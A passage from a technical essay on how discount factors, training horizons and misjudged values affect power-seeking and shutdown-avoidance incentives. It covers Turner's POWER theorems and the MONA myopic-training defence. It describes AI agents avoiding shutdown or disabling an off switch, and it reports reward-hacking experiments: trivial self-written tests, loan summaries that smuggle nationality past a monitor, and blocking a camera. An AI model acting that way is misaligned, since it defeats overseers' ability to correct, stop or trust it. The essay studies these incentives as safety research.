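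A tendency can also rise and then fall as the agent becomes less patient. In another example from Turner's thesis, with the same high-leaning distribution, the chance that going up is optimal is (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20. This peaks at about 54% when γ is 1/2 and is 1/2 at both γ = 0 and γ = 1, so only agents with intermediate discount factors have any tendency to go up.

### When impatience changes the best action

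The probabilities above are averages over many reward functions. For a single reward function, the best action stays the same over a range of discount factors and then switches. Turner and colleagues call this switch an optimal policy shift.

Suppose shutdown is worth 0.6, every waiting state 0.5 and the best end state 0.9. Carrying on through k waiting states to the best end state is worth 0.5 + 0.4γᵏ, which is more than shutdown when γᵏ is above 1/4. To prefer carrying on, the agent needs a γ above 0.87 with ten waiting states, 0.93 with 20 and 0.986 with 100.

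Impatience can also make an agent avoid shutdown. Suppose there are ten waiting states worth 0.7 each, the best end state is worth only 0.4, and shutdown is still worth 0.6. An agent with a γ of 0.9 shuts down because it gives enough weight to the poor end state. An agent with a γ of 0.8 continues because it gives more weight to the waiting states. Lowering γ still favours shutdown on average, because it shifts weight from the end states, where the agent can pick the best one, to the waiting states, which are on average no better than shutdown.

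Turner and colleagues give an exact condition for when such shifts are possible in a deterministic environment. Some reward function has a best action that changes with γ if, and only if, the agent can move from its current state to two states A and B where:

- B leads in one step to a state C, and A does not.
- Either the agent cannot move straight to C from its current state, or A leads neither back to itself nor to B.

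In the small world, A is shutdown, B is the first waiting state and C is whatever comes after B. If A has a reward of 0.1, C has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, a very impatient agent takes the small reward at A, while a more patient one passes through B to reach C. When the agent cannot reach C directly, it switches to B by the time γ reaches about 0.115, even if the route through A also leads to C later.

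Turner and colleagues point out that most deterministic environments meet this condition. An exception is a world where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, so at any γ it can go straight to the best state and stay there. Meeting the condition means that the optimal policy could change with γ for some reward function, but we can't infer from it how many reward functions this applies to.

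A reward function can shift only finitely many times as γ changes. In a world with N states, the ranking of any two courses of action can reverse at most 2N−1 times, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that the limit is N−1. They also show that almost no reward functions shift at any particular γ if rewards come from a continuous distribution. The chance that an action is optimal therefore changes smoothly with patience, as it does in the small world, even though each agent switches abruptly.

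### Goals that impatience does not affect

For some reward functions, the optimal choices don't change with γ. Turner proves that in a deterministic environment these include any function that rewards one state and gives nothing elsewhere. An agent with such a function takes the shortest route to the rewarded state and stays there if it can. If only one end state in the small world has a reward, carrying on is optimal at every γ above 0, even with 1,000 waiting states, because even a very heavily discounted reward is worth more than shutdown, which gives no reward.

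This result is sensitive to small changes, because impatience can change a single-minded agent's choice once it has anything else to gain or lose along the way. If shutdown gives 1% of the end state's reward, an agent facing 1,000 waiting states needs a γ above about 0.995 to carry on. A small penalty at each waiting state has a similar effect.

Chance can also create a shift. Suppose one action reaches the rewarded state immediately half the time and otherwise never reaches it, while another always reaches it one step later. The first action is better when γ is below 1/2, and the second is better when γ is above 1/2. The shift in Turner's counterexample for stochastic environments also occurs at γ = 1/2.

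These cases matter because tasks may resemble single goals more than random rewards spread over every state. In the 2020 version, Turner and colleagues suspected that seeking power would be optimal for goals such as cleaning rooms, making coffee or creating a vaccine, since a deactivated agent collects no reward for any of them, but they left this to future work. A low γ does not weaken the argument when shutdown is worth nothing to the agent and waiting carries no penalty, but it does when shutdown has some value or resisting it carries a penalty.

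A further theorem weakens the link between γ and behaviour. For any reward function and any γ between 0 and 1, one can construct another reward function that has exactly the same optimal policies at a different γ. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, one can simply set each state's new reward to the total discounted reward that a patient agent could obtain from there. The impatient agent then acts as the patient one would, because the new rewards already include the later rewards.

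A low discount factor therefore rules out farsighted behaviour only if the rewards stay fixed. The calculations in this section draw rewards from the same distribution at every γ, so they do not cover the case where a designer lowers γ and compensates by rewarding intermediate progress.

### How delay lowers POWER

Delay affects POWER in much the same way as it affects the chance of carrying on. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that must pass through a corridor of states, with no choices, before reaching a state with more options. If ℓ is the number of steps to that state and rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, then

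POWER at the start of the corridor = (1−γ^ℓ) × mean reward + γ^ℓ × POWER at the end

The agent gets an average reward during the forced steps and has its full range of options only afterwards. The POWER of the small world's first waiting state, 1/2 + γᵏ⁻¹/4, is an example.

Under these assumptions, delay lowers POWER because every state's POWER is at least the mean reward. If the states in the corridor tended to be better than those beyond it, a longer corridor could raise POWER instead.

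The rule also shows when a larger but more distant set of options is worth more than a smaller, nearer one. Suppose one state lets the agent choose immediately between two permanent outcomes, while another leads through one forced step to a choice among three. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 at the first state and 1/2 + γ/4 at the second. The second state therefore has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3, meaning the agent is patient enough to wait for the larger set of options. Turner and colleagues' 2020 version includes an example with this threshold.

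An agent must be more patient when the delay is longer. If the second state required ten forced steps instead of one, γ would have to be above about 0.96.

### Agents that care only about the next step

Researchers call an agent with a γ of 0 greedy, the opposite extreme from an agent that maximizes average reward. Setting γ = 0 in the discounted sum leaves only the reward of the current state, which the agent has already received, so every action would count as optimal. Turner and colleagues instead consider the limit as γ approaches 0. In that limit, the agent moves to whichever next state has the highest reward and uses later rewards only to break ties.

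At γ = 0, in a deterministic environment with independent, identically distributed rewards, each possible next state is equally likely to be the best, so no action is favoured, however many options it opens up later. This matches the small world's formula, which gives a 1/2 chance of carrying on. In the two-room world, shutdown, the left room and the right room are each optimal a third of the time.

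Greedy agents can still avoid shutdown most of the time. If the agent could enter nine other states next, it chooses shutdown only one time in ten, but it is just as likely to choose shutdown as any one of the others. Only agents that give some weight to later rewards favour an action for the options it preserves, and the preference is weak when that weight is small. With one waiting state and γ = 0.1, the chance of carrying on is 52.5%.

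Both conditions on the result are necessary. If the rewards are not identically distributed, a greedy agent will favour whichever next state tends to have the higher reward. Random transitions can also create a tendency that has nothing to do with keeping options open, as Turner shows with an example of three actions. The first action leads to state 1, the second leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and the third leads to state 3. Under uniform rewards, the first action is optimal 5/12 of the time, the second 1/4 and the third 1/3. The second is optimal least often because its expected reward is the average of two states' rewards, which is seldom the highest available.

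### Short-term and long-term POWER

Impatient and patient agents also differ in where they have the most POWER. At γ = 0, POWER is the expected reward of the best next state, so in a deterministic environment with identically distributed rewards, it is highest where the agent can choose among the most next states. Near γ = 1, it depends on the long-run outcomes the agent can still reach. Turner's thesis calls these short-term and long-term POWER and gives an example where the action that leads to more short-term POWER leads to less long-term POWER.

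A busy junction whose roads all end nearby might offer high short-term POWER, while a narrow road to a large city offers more in the long term. Turner suggests that greedier agents might tend to accumulate short-term POWER and very patient agents long-term POWER. But a fully greedy agent (γ = 0) ignores how many choices it will have after its next move, so any tendency to seek short-term POWER can appear only when γ is above 0.

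When γ is near 1, an agent often has no POWER left to gain. At γ = 1, an agent that can stay where it is can't increase its expected POWER by moving, because it can already reach everything it could reach after moving. If every state can be reached from every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1, since travel time no longer matters.

Numerical experiments on gridworlds show the change between these extremes. In a gridworld, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put at each step. The experimenters drew each cell's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, computed the optimal policy for each set of rewards, and averaged the results to estimate POWER at every cell. On a 3×3 grid, POWER was higher in the centre than in the corners.

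They then compared discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99 in a maze. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at all junctions regardless of location. At γ = 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the centre of the maze. For example, two junctions offered the same number of immediate moves, but one was within seven steps of every cell, while the other was at least ten steps from the far corner. Only the patient agent had noticeably more POWER at the first junction. POWER changed in the same way between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in a larger, irregular grid of 220 cells.

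The pattern at low γ follows almost directly from the number of moves available in each cell. An agent at a dead end can stay or go back, so it has two possible next cells, and with uniformly distributed rewards the better of the two averages 0.67. A corridor offers three possible next cells and a three-way junction offers four, so the best reward averages 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

The pattern at high γ is easier to misread. Each map colours its cells relative to its own highest and lowest POWER, so a few bright cells may have only slightly more POWER than the rest. Turner and colleagues' bound for states that can reach each other in one step limits the difference in POWER between neighbouring cells to 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent has fewer best positions, and it also gains less by occupying them.

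The experiments measured POWER on grids where the agent could always return to any cell it had left. Adding a shutdown cell would change the results, because POWER there is 1/2 at every γ. In a connected grid of 220 ordinary cells, each cell's POWER approaches about 0.995 as γ approaches 1, so a very patient agent would lose about half its POWER by shutting down.

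## Do real agents care only about average long-run reward?

Real agents probably don't care only about average long-run reward, judging by how developers train them. Published methods for training language-model agents usually give equal weight to all reward within a task and no weight to reward after it. This differs from both average reward and ordinary discounting. It can give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown until its task ends and none afterwards. The agent may still behave differently, because it need not adopt the time preference built into its training.

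### An agent that can always wait

Rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect the long-run average, so an agent that maximises this average has no reason to act soon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which this leads to permanent delay. An agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action. If it takes that action at step k, it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k. The reward is 0.5 for acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100.

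An agent that lives for m steps does best to wait until step m to act. In the limit of an endless life, it never acts and so receives nothing, although it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

Hutter's argument uses this limit of longer and longer lifetimes. Under average reward itself, all policies tie, because a single reward doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. But if an agent that acted at step k received (k−1)/k at every later step, its average reward would be (k−1)/k. Acting later would then always be better, so there would be no best time to act.

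Both versions need a reward that depends on an ever-growing step count, which a finite MDP cannot represent. Every finite MDP has an average-optimal policy, so the agent does not have to wait forever. But the agent is still indifferent to delay, so it has no reason to hurry towards power unless it might lose the opportunity by waiting.

Discounting removes the indifference. In Hutter's original example, an agent with discount factor γ gains from waiting at step k only if k is below 1/√(1−γ), so it acts at step 4 if γ is 0.9 and at step 32 if γ is 0.999.

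### The case for average reward

Some reinforcement learning theorists still prefer average reward for tasks with no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature of a data centre.

Their main argument concerns agents that cannot represent every policy. A discounted-optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every state, and in a large environment a neural network usually can't represent one. Among the policies it can represent, one does better from some states and another from others, and the definition of optimality doesn't rank them. Average reward gives each policy a single score, so there is always a best one among those the network can represent.

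Discounting doesn't affect how policies rank if we score each policy by averaging its discounted values over all states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. This score equals the policy's average reward divided by 1−γ, and 1−γ is the same for every policy.

But common algorithms do not maximise that score. They choose whichever action has the highest discounted value from the current state, so γ affects what they do. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that arrives after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the choice and the larger reward comes on the fifth, the agent prefers the larger reward only when γ is above about 0.84. Setting γ very close to 1 does not reliably fix this, because the agent cannot know in advance how close it needs to be, and many algorithms become unstable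 as γ approaches 1.

Later work from the same group made high discount factors easier to use. In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik, Wan and colleagues take average reward as the agent's goal and treat γ as a setting of the learning algorithm. They subtract the average reward from every reward before learning from it. In a three-state example, the discounted value of one state rises from 6.15 at γ = 0.8 to 101.01 at γ = 0.99, although the differences between states barely change. After subtraction, the same state has values of 1.15 and 1.01, so the algorithm no longer has to learn a large constant that doesn't affect its choices. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that a version of the method also improved deep reinforcement learning algorithms on average.

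Naik and colleagues (2019) make a good case for using average reward in some tasks, but their argument offers limited support for the shutdown theorems. It assumes that a policy's long-run behaviour does not depend on where the agent starts. That is reasonable for a packet router that keeps returning to similar situations, but it fails if the agent can enter a shutdown state and never leave, as in the theorems.

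### Average reward with some impatience

An agent can put long-run reward first and still prefer to receive it sooner. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes an algorithm that compares actions first by average reward, then by how much extra reward a policy collects before settling to that average, and finally by how soon the reward arrives.

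His example has two loops. One gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1 per step, so an average-reward agent is indifferent between them. The algorithm prefers the first loop because its rewards come earlier.

Another tie appears once the agent has settled on the first loop, because a single detour through the second would not lower either of the first two measures. At γ = 0.999, the algorithm's estimates for staying and for taking the detour are almost equal, at 0.493 and 0.492. It therefore makes a second set of estimates at γ = 0.8, which it uses only to break ties among actions that are equally good in the long run. In this second set, the estimate is 0.555 for staying and 0.145 for the detour.

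This kind of impatience prevents pointless delay without weakening the incentive to avoid shutdown. If a goal makes some outcome other than shutdown strictly best in the long run, the agent still heads for that outcome, however long it takes to reach.

### What other time preferences do to shutdown incentives

Discounting by a constant factor γ, known as exponential discounting, weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown when the benefits of continuing are far away, as we saw in the small world. It also keeps the agent's plans consistent, because the trade-off between two future rewards depends only on the time between them.

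A consistent plan can still put off a worthwhile task forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is, at a cost of 1 per step, or walk to a goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. There is no further cost once it reaches the goal. Walking costs 15 in total, while the total cost of staying grows without limit. But for any γ below about 0.916, staying has the lower discounted cost, so the agent never sets out. An average-reward agent would reach the goal, so permanent delay is not unique to average reward.

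Hyperbolic discounting makes the agent's impatience depend on how near the rewards are. Hutter mentions evidence from psychology and economics that people mind a one-day delay more if it starts today than if it starts in a year. A simple version divides a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Suppose an agent can have 10 on some day or 15 three days later. If the first reward is ten days away, their values are 0.91 and 1.07, so the agent plans to wait. Once the first reward is less than five days away, the agent prefers it. On the day it arrives, the values are 10 and 3.75, and the agent takes the smaller reward. An exponential discounter with γ above about 0.87 would prefer the larger reward however far away the two rewards are.

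Such changes of mind can work for or against shutdown. The agent may plan to carry on but then accept shutdown because that brings a smaller, earlier reward, or plan to comply but then resist for the same reason. An agent that foresees its own change of mind also has a reason to prevent it, so one that expects to accept shutdown later could disable the off switch while it still prefers to carry on. A consistent agent with the same initial plan would not need to do this, so hyperbolic discounting can create an incentive to act against shutdown early.

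Some departures from exponential discounting don't have this effect. Hutter shows that an agent stays consistent if the weight on each reward depends on how many steps into the agent's life it arrives, rather than on how far away it is now. If the weight at step k is 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight falls within about the next k steps. An agent that is 1,000 steps old therefore looks about 1,000 steps ahead, and it becomes more patient as it ages. Its incentive to avoid shutdown to preserve distant options would also grow.

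A fixed episode gives every reward full weight until a deadline and no weight after it. In the small world, suppose R steps remain and it takes k steps to reach a choice among three end states. With uniform rewards, the chance that carrying on is optimal is

1/2 + (R−k)/(4R)

if R is at least k, and 1/2 otherwise. With k = 20, this is 0.745 when 1,000 steps remain, 0.70 when 100 remain and 0.55 when 25 remain. With 20 steps or fewer, the agent can no longer benefit from the end states, and it is as likely to prefer shutdown as not.

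The step-for-step theorem extends to episodes of fixed length, because its proof works for any fixed weights on the steps, including equal weights up to a deadline. So avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal even in a short episode when the agent's alternative is a state where it can settle immediately. The average-reward theorems don't extend to such episodes, because they don't account for how long it takes to reach an outcome.

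### What counts as a step

We can't interpret a discount factor without knowing how long a step lasts. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) writes the factor as γ = e^(−β), where β is the rate of discounting per unit of time. If a step lasts Δ units, the factor per step is e^(−βΔ). An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.99 per day and acts once a second therefore has a γ of about 0.99999988 per step.

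The problem is worse for language models because a step has no obvious length. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of training environments for language-model agents, describes three conventions in which a step can be a token (a word or part of a word), a complete reply, or a whole interaction with the environment. The table applies γ = 0.99 to a task in which the model writes 20 replies of 500 tokens each and receives a reward at the end.

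| What counts as a step | Number of steps | Weight on the final reward at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 10,000 | About 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Reply | 20 | 0.83 |
| Whole interaction | 1 | 1 |

The same number describes an agent that ignores the outcome, one that is mildly impatient and one that does not discount at all. Agent tasks can also be much longer than this. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives typical lengths of 100,000 to a million tokens, over 10 to more than 100 turns.

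### How developers train language-model agents

Most published methods avoid the problem by setting γ to 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all frameworks for training language models do this and that researchers rarely explore other values. Because each episode has a limited length, the total reward stays finite without discounting.

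Individual papers agree. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, a technical report on an openly released reasoning model, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They report that these settings worked best, although traditional reinforcement learning usually treats them as suboptimal. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls γ = 1 common practice, and *TPPO* (October 2026) still uses it in its main experiments. For agents that act over many turns, *SAPO* (2026) models each run as a finite episode with a reward on completion. These sources mostly describe academic work and open models, so the largest companies may train their own systems differently.

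γ is usually set to 1 to avoid penalising long answers, which has little to do with making agents patient. When the only reward comes at the end, a lower γ makes a correct long answer worth less than a correct short one. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives this reason for setting γ to 1.

Liu and colleagues showed that the discount factor γ affects how many turns a model takes. They trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. With lower values of γ, the model used fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 needed by the best strategy of halving the range each time. With γ = 1, a model that eventually finds the number has no incentive to find it quickly.

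Developers can add time pressure in other ways. Yang and colleagues describe methods that subtract reward for long answers or give no reward to answers over a fixed length. So a model trained with γ = 1 can still have an incentive to finish quickly.

An undiscounted episodic objective and an average-reward objective count different parts of the future. Suppose a coding agent receives 1 if its finished program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise, including when someone shuts it down before it finishes. At γ = 1, shutdown before it finishes eliminates the agent's whole chance of success, whether the tests are one step away or 1,000. Shutdown after the tests does not change its reward. An average-reward agent would ignore the temporary reward for the program and care only about the endless period afterwards.

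The same holds for other instrumental actions. If an agent can raise its chance of success by ten percentage points by gaining extra access on the first of 100 turns, that access is worth 0.1 in expected reward without discounting, but only about 0.04 with a γ of 0.99 per turn. The agent gets no reward for resources that become useful only after the episode. Its incentive to resist being stopped also depends on how developers score interrupted runs, since an agent that receives full reward for stopping when asked gains nothing by resisting.

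The training objective creates these incentives, but training may not teach the agent to follow them well. *From Reasoning to Agentic* notes that GRPO, a widely used training method, gives every token in a run the same credit for the result. The paper estimates that over 100 turns, the signal about any one action is roughly 100 times noisier than in a single-turn task. An agent may therefore fail to learn an action whose benefit comes much later, even though the objective fully rewards it.

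### Training an agent to be short-sighted

Developers can also make training short-sighted on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this as a defence against multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. They developed their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), at Google DeepMind.

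Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA uses only the reward for that step, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds an approval reward based on how helpful the action seems likely to be later. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its consequences. The agent then has no incentive to set up a later reward hack, because later rewards do not affect the training of earlier actions.

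MONA uses the previous section's result that a short-sighted agent can act like a patient one if its immediate rewards already reflect later ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the full task if the overseer's approval is perfect. In practice the foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent should learn only long-term plans that the overseer can recognise as good.

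They tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times, followed by code that passed it without solving the problem. For a sorting task, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers told both agents to act as bad programmers. They did this because the underlying model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

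In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its decisions.

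The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. It could earn more by first blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. Using the original experiment's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent cheated 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's own training code sets γ to 1 and makes the agent short-sighted by cutting each run into short episodes, so γ alone would wrongly suggest that the agent is trained to look far ahead.

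The results depend heavily on the approval reward. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid with one learned from data. In the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task correctly only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs, and he attributes the failures to too little training. More worryingly, when Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, the agent learned to pass on nationality again. Approval that depends on real outcomes brings back the incentive that short-sighted training was meant to remove.

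MONA also limits performance, because the agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. An example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but present it as an option for more capable ones.

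With this method, the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown depends on the overseer's judgement instead of the agent's later rewards. If the overseer approves of actions that keep the agent running, training will still reinforce them. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

### Training discounts and an agent's own time preference

Engineers often choose γ to make learning work better, for example by lowering it when the model is inaccurate, so it need not reflect a preference. The trained agent is a network that turns inputs into actions, and nothing in it has to correspond to γ. Farquhar and colleagues note that short-sighted training can produce behaviour that works over longer periods. For example, language models first learn by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

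An agent trained in episodes that end at a fixed point may still care about what happens afterward. Suppose one coding agent wants only to pass the current tests, and another wants people to keep using it for years. If passing the tests serves both aims, the two agents behave identically throughout training and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. They may differ only when someone proposes to shut them down after the task. Farquhar and colleagues make the related point about MONA that if developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

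The training horizon still matters because it determines which behaviour gets reinforced. In one experiment on the grid, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behaviour and taught the agent to do the task properly, in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch needed. The agent had already learned to block the camera, so the change came from the incentives rather than a failure to discover the trick.

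But they could not turn this into a general guarantee. In one simple example, an agent that optimises a single step happens to take a path with a total reward of 91, while an agent that optimises two steps takes one with a total of −91. A short-sighted agent can also begin a long reward hack by accident if the first stage gives a high reward immediately. The horizon used in training is therefore some evidence about how an agent will behave, but researchers have to test the agent's choices to learn its actual time preference.

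## What changes when the agent misjudges how good states are?

Misjudging states can weaken an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on what the agent gets wrong. An agent that can't find most of its options behaves much like an impatient one, while an agent that overrates its options avoids shutdown more often than an optimal agent would. Below, the agent's goal and discount factor stay fixed, and only its judgement changes.

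### POWER for an agent that can't find every option

Ordinary POWER counts everything an optimal policy could achieve, so anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win. In *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, a talk from June 2020, TurnTrout gave a more extreme example, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Your average optimal value is still high, because human brains are not secure systems and some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate the soldiers. He proposed measuring how well you could achieve various goals with the plans you can think of.

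Turner and colleagues made this precise in an appendix to their 2021 paper. They describe a bounded agent by a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the best policy the agent knows about. The agent's POWER is then

POWER relative to pol = E[(1−γ) × V_pol(s′, γ)]

s′ is the state the agent moves to next under its own policy, and V_pol is the value that policy actually achieves from there. E averages over reward functions and any randomness in the environment. At γ = 1, the definition uses the limit as γ approaches 1. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

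Their example uses the world described earlier, which has two easy end states on the left, and one easy and two hidden end states on the right. The table gives POWER at γ = 1 when rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER after going left | POWER after going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
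| How to reach the three easy end states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The bounded agent in the second row gains more POWER by going left, while the optimal agent in the third row gains more by going right. If they care only about the end states, the bounded agent goes left for two thirds of reward functions, and the optimal agent goes right for three fifths. A theorem about optimal policies can therefore predict the wrong direction for an agent that doesn't know its environment well.

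The first column also shows that a bounded agent can gain POWER by learning, without moving. This helps with a puzzle Rob Miles raised after the 2020 talk. If an agent in a box has a good plan for getting out, it already seems to have the power it would gain by escaping. TurnTrout agreed that this was a serious problem for measuring power by optimal value, since an agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect its power to rise. But an agent that wrongly thinks escape is too hard gains power when someone lets it out.

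The definition is hard to apply because someone has to say which policies the agent can find. When Ben Pace asked how to do this, TurnTrout suggested limiting the data the agent receives or stopping its search after a fixed time, but said he had no clean answer. Daniel Filan also pointed out that a trained game-playing network is not obviously a function that takes a goal as input. TurnTrout accepted this and defended the definition as a conceptual tool, at least at that early stage. So we may not be able to compute a trained system's POWER even if we can observe everything it does.

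### Ignorance in the small world

Suppose the agent in the small world, with its k waiting states, knows how to reach only one of the three end states and acts as though the other two did not exist. With uniform rewards, the value of carrying on is then a weighted average of rewards that each have a mean of 1/2. The chance that carrying on beats shutdown is 1/2 at every discount factor, even if the agent cares only about average reward.

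If the agent knows how to reach two or three of the end states, the earlier formula gives its chance of carrying on, where n is the number of end states it knows how to reach. With 20 waiting states, the chances are as follows.

| End states the agent can reach | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Two | 0.520 | 0.636 | 0.667 |
| Three | 0.530 | 0.704 | 0.750 |

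Ignorance and impatience can produce the same behaviour. With 20 waiting states, an almost perfectly patient agent that knows two end states avoids shutdown about as often as an agent that knows all three and has a discount factor γ of 0.98. But only the first agent would avoid shutdown more often if it learned about the third end state.

These figures assume that what the agent knows is independent of what it wants. Training can link the two, because a learner tends to keep doing whatever earned it reward. An agent might know only one end state, and know it because that state gave the most reward during training. Its chance of carrying on is then 1/2 + γᵏ/4, the same as the optimal agent's, even though it doesn't know the other two end states.

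### Errors in comparing outcomes

An agent that knows how to reach every end state can still misjudge how good those states are. Suppose a very patient agent, for which only shutdown and the end states matter, adds a fixed error to its estimate of the value of carrying on. Without the error, it carries on 75% of the time. On a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, underestimating by 0.1 lowers this to 65%, and underestimating by 0.25 lowers it to about 50%. Overestimating by the same amounts raises it to 84% and 92%. An agent that overestimates the value of carrying on can therefore resist shutdown even when shutdown would serve its goals better.

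The error matters much less if it is as likely to be positive as negative. An error of 0.25 in either direction only lowers the chance of carrying on from 75% to 71%. An error much larger than the rewards would lower it to 50%, the same as choosing between the two actions at random.

That result changes if the agent misjudges each outcome separately. Suppose it makes independent errors of the same kind about shutdown and each of the three end states, then heads for whichever looks best. The four outcomes are interchangeable, so each looks best a quarter of the time. The agent often chooses the wrong outcome, but it avoids shutdown 75% of the time, as an optimal agent does, however large its errors are.

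To predict how often an inaccurate agent will avoid shutdown, we need to know whether it is guessing between actions or between outcomes. An agent that guesses between outcomes is still more likely to take the action that leads to more of them, but the number of outcomes behind each action has no effect if the agent guesses between actions.

### How a shallow planner regains the tendency

Now suppose the agent can see only d steps ahead, where d is between 1 and k. From the start it can see shutdown and the first d waiting states, but not the end states. It has to estimate the value of everything further on. If v is its estimate of the average reward per step beyond its view, then

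chance of carrying on = (1−γᵈ)/2 + γᵈv

An agent that assumes the unseen future is average sets v at 1/2, and its chance of carrying on is 1/2 at any γ. More patience doesn't raise that chance, because the agent doesn't know that carrying on could lead to something better.

The agent could instead have learned, from many tasks with different rewards, that positions with more options tend to turn out better. The average value of what lies beyond the last state it can see is 1/2 + γᵏ⁻ᵈ/4, which is exactly that state's POWER. If we put this in place of v, the planning depth d cancels out:

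chance of carrying on = 1/2 + γᵏ/4

This is the optimal agent's formula. With 20 waiting states and γ = 0.99, the agent carries on 70% of the time whether it can see one step ahead or 20.

This supports TurnTrout's remark, in the 2019 exchange about farsightedness, that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only near its current state. POWER is a position's average value over many goals, so it is a sensible estimate of the position's worth when an agent doesn't yet know what its options will be worth under its current goal. Chess programs have long used similar estimates, scoring positions higher for extra pieces and freedom of movement when they can't calculate to the end of the game.

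The heuristic also earns more reward. When a very patient agent can't see the end states until it gets near them and treats the unseen future as average, it makes the wrong choice about shutdown 28% of the time and receives an average reward of 0.75 per step. If it uses POWER instead, it is wrong 16% of the time and receives 0.78. An optimal agent receives 0.80. Training that rewards good results therefore favors shallow planners that learn to value options, at least in worlds like this one.

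The shallow planner still makes mistakes that an optimal agent would not. It values the unseen end states at their average even when all three are bad for its particular goal, so it sometimes carries on when it should shut down. If it learned its estimate of their value in places with more or better options than the small world has, it will also carry on more often than an optimal agent.

Engineers use the same combination of short search and learned valuation. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that sums the discounted rewards of its next few steps and a learned estimate of the long-term value near the end of the plan. On one simulated task, looking five steps ahead earned much more reward than looking one step ahead, and it triggered the system's safety override less often. Looking nine steps ahead made no difference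 in the end. Because the learned estimate covers later rewards, a planning depth of five steps would be a poor guide to how far ahead this agent takes consequences into account.

### How much reward can bad estimates cost?

A standard result limits the damage that inaccurate valuations can do. Suppose an agent's estimate of every state's value is within ε of the true optimal value. At each step, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that the agent's total discounted reward falls short of the optimum by at most

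2γε/(1−γ)

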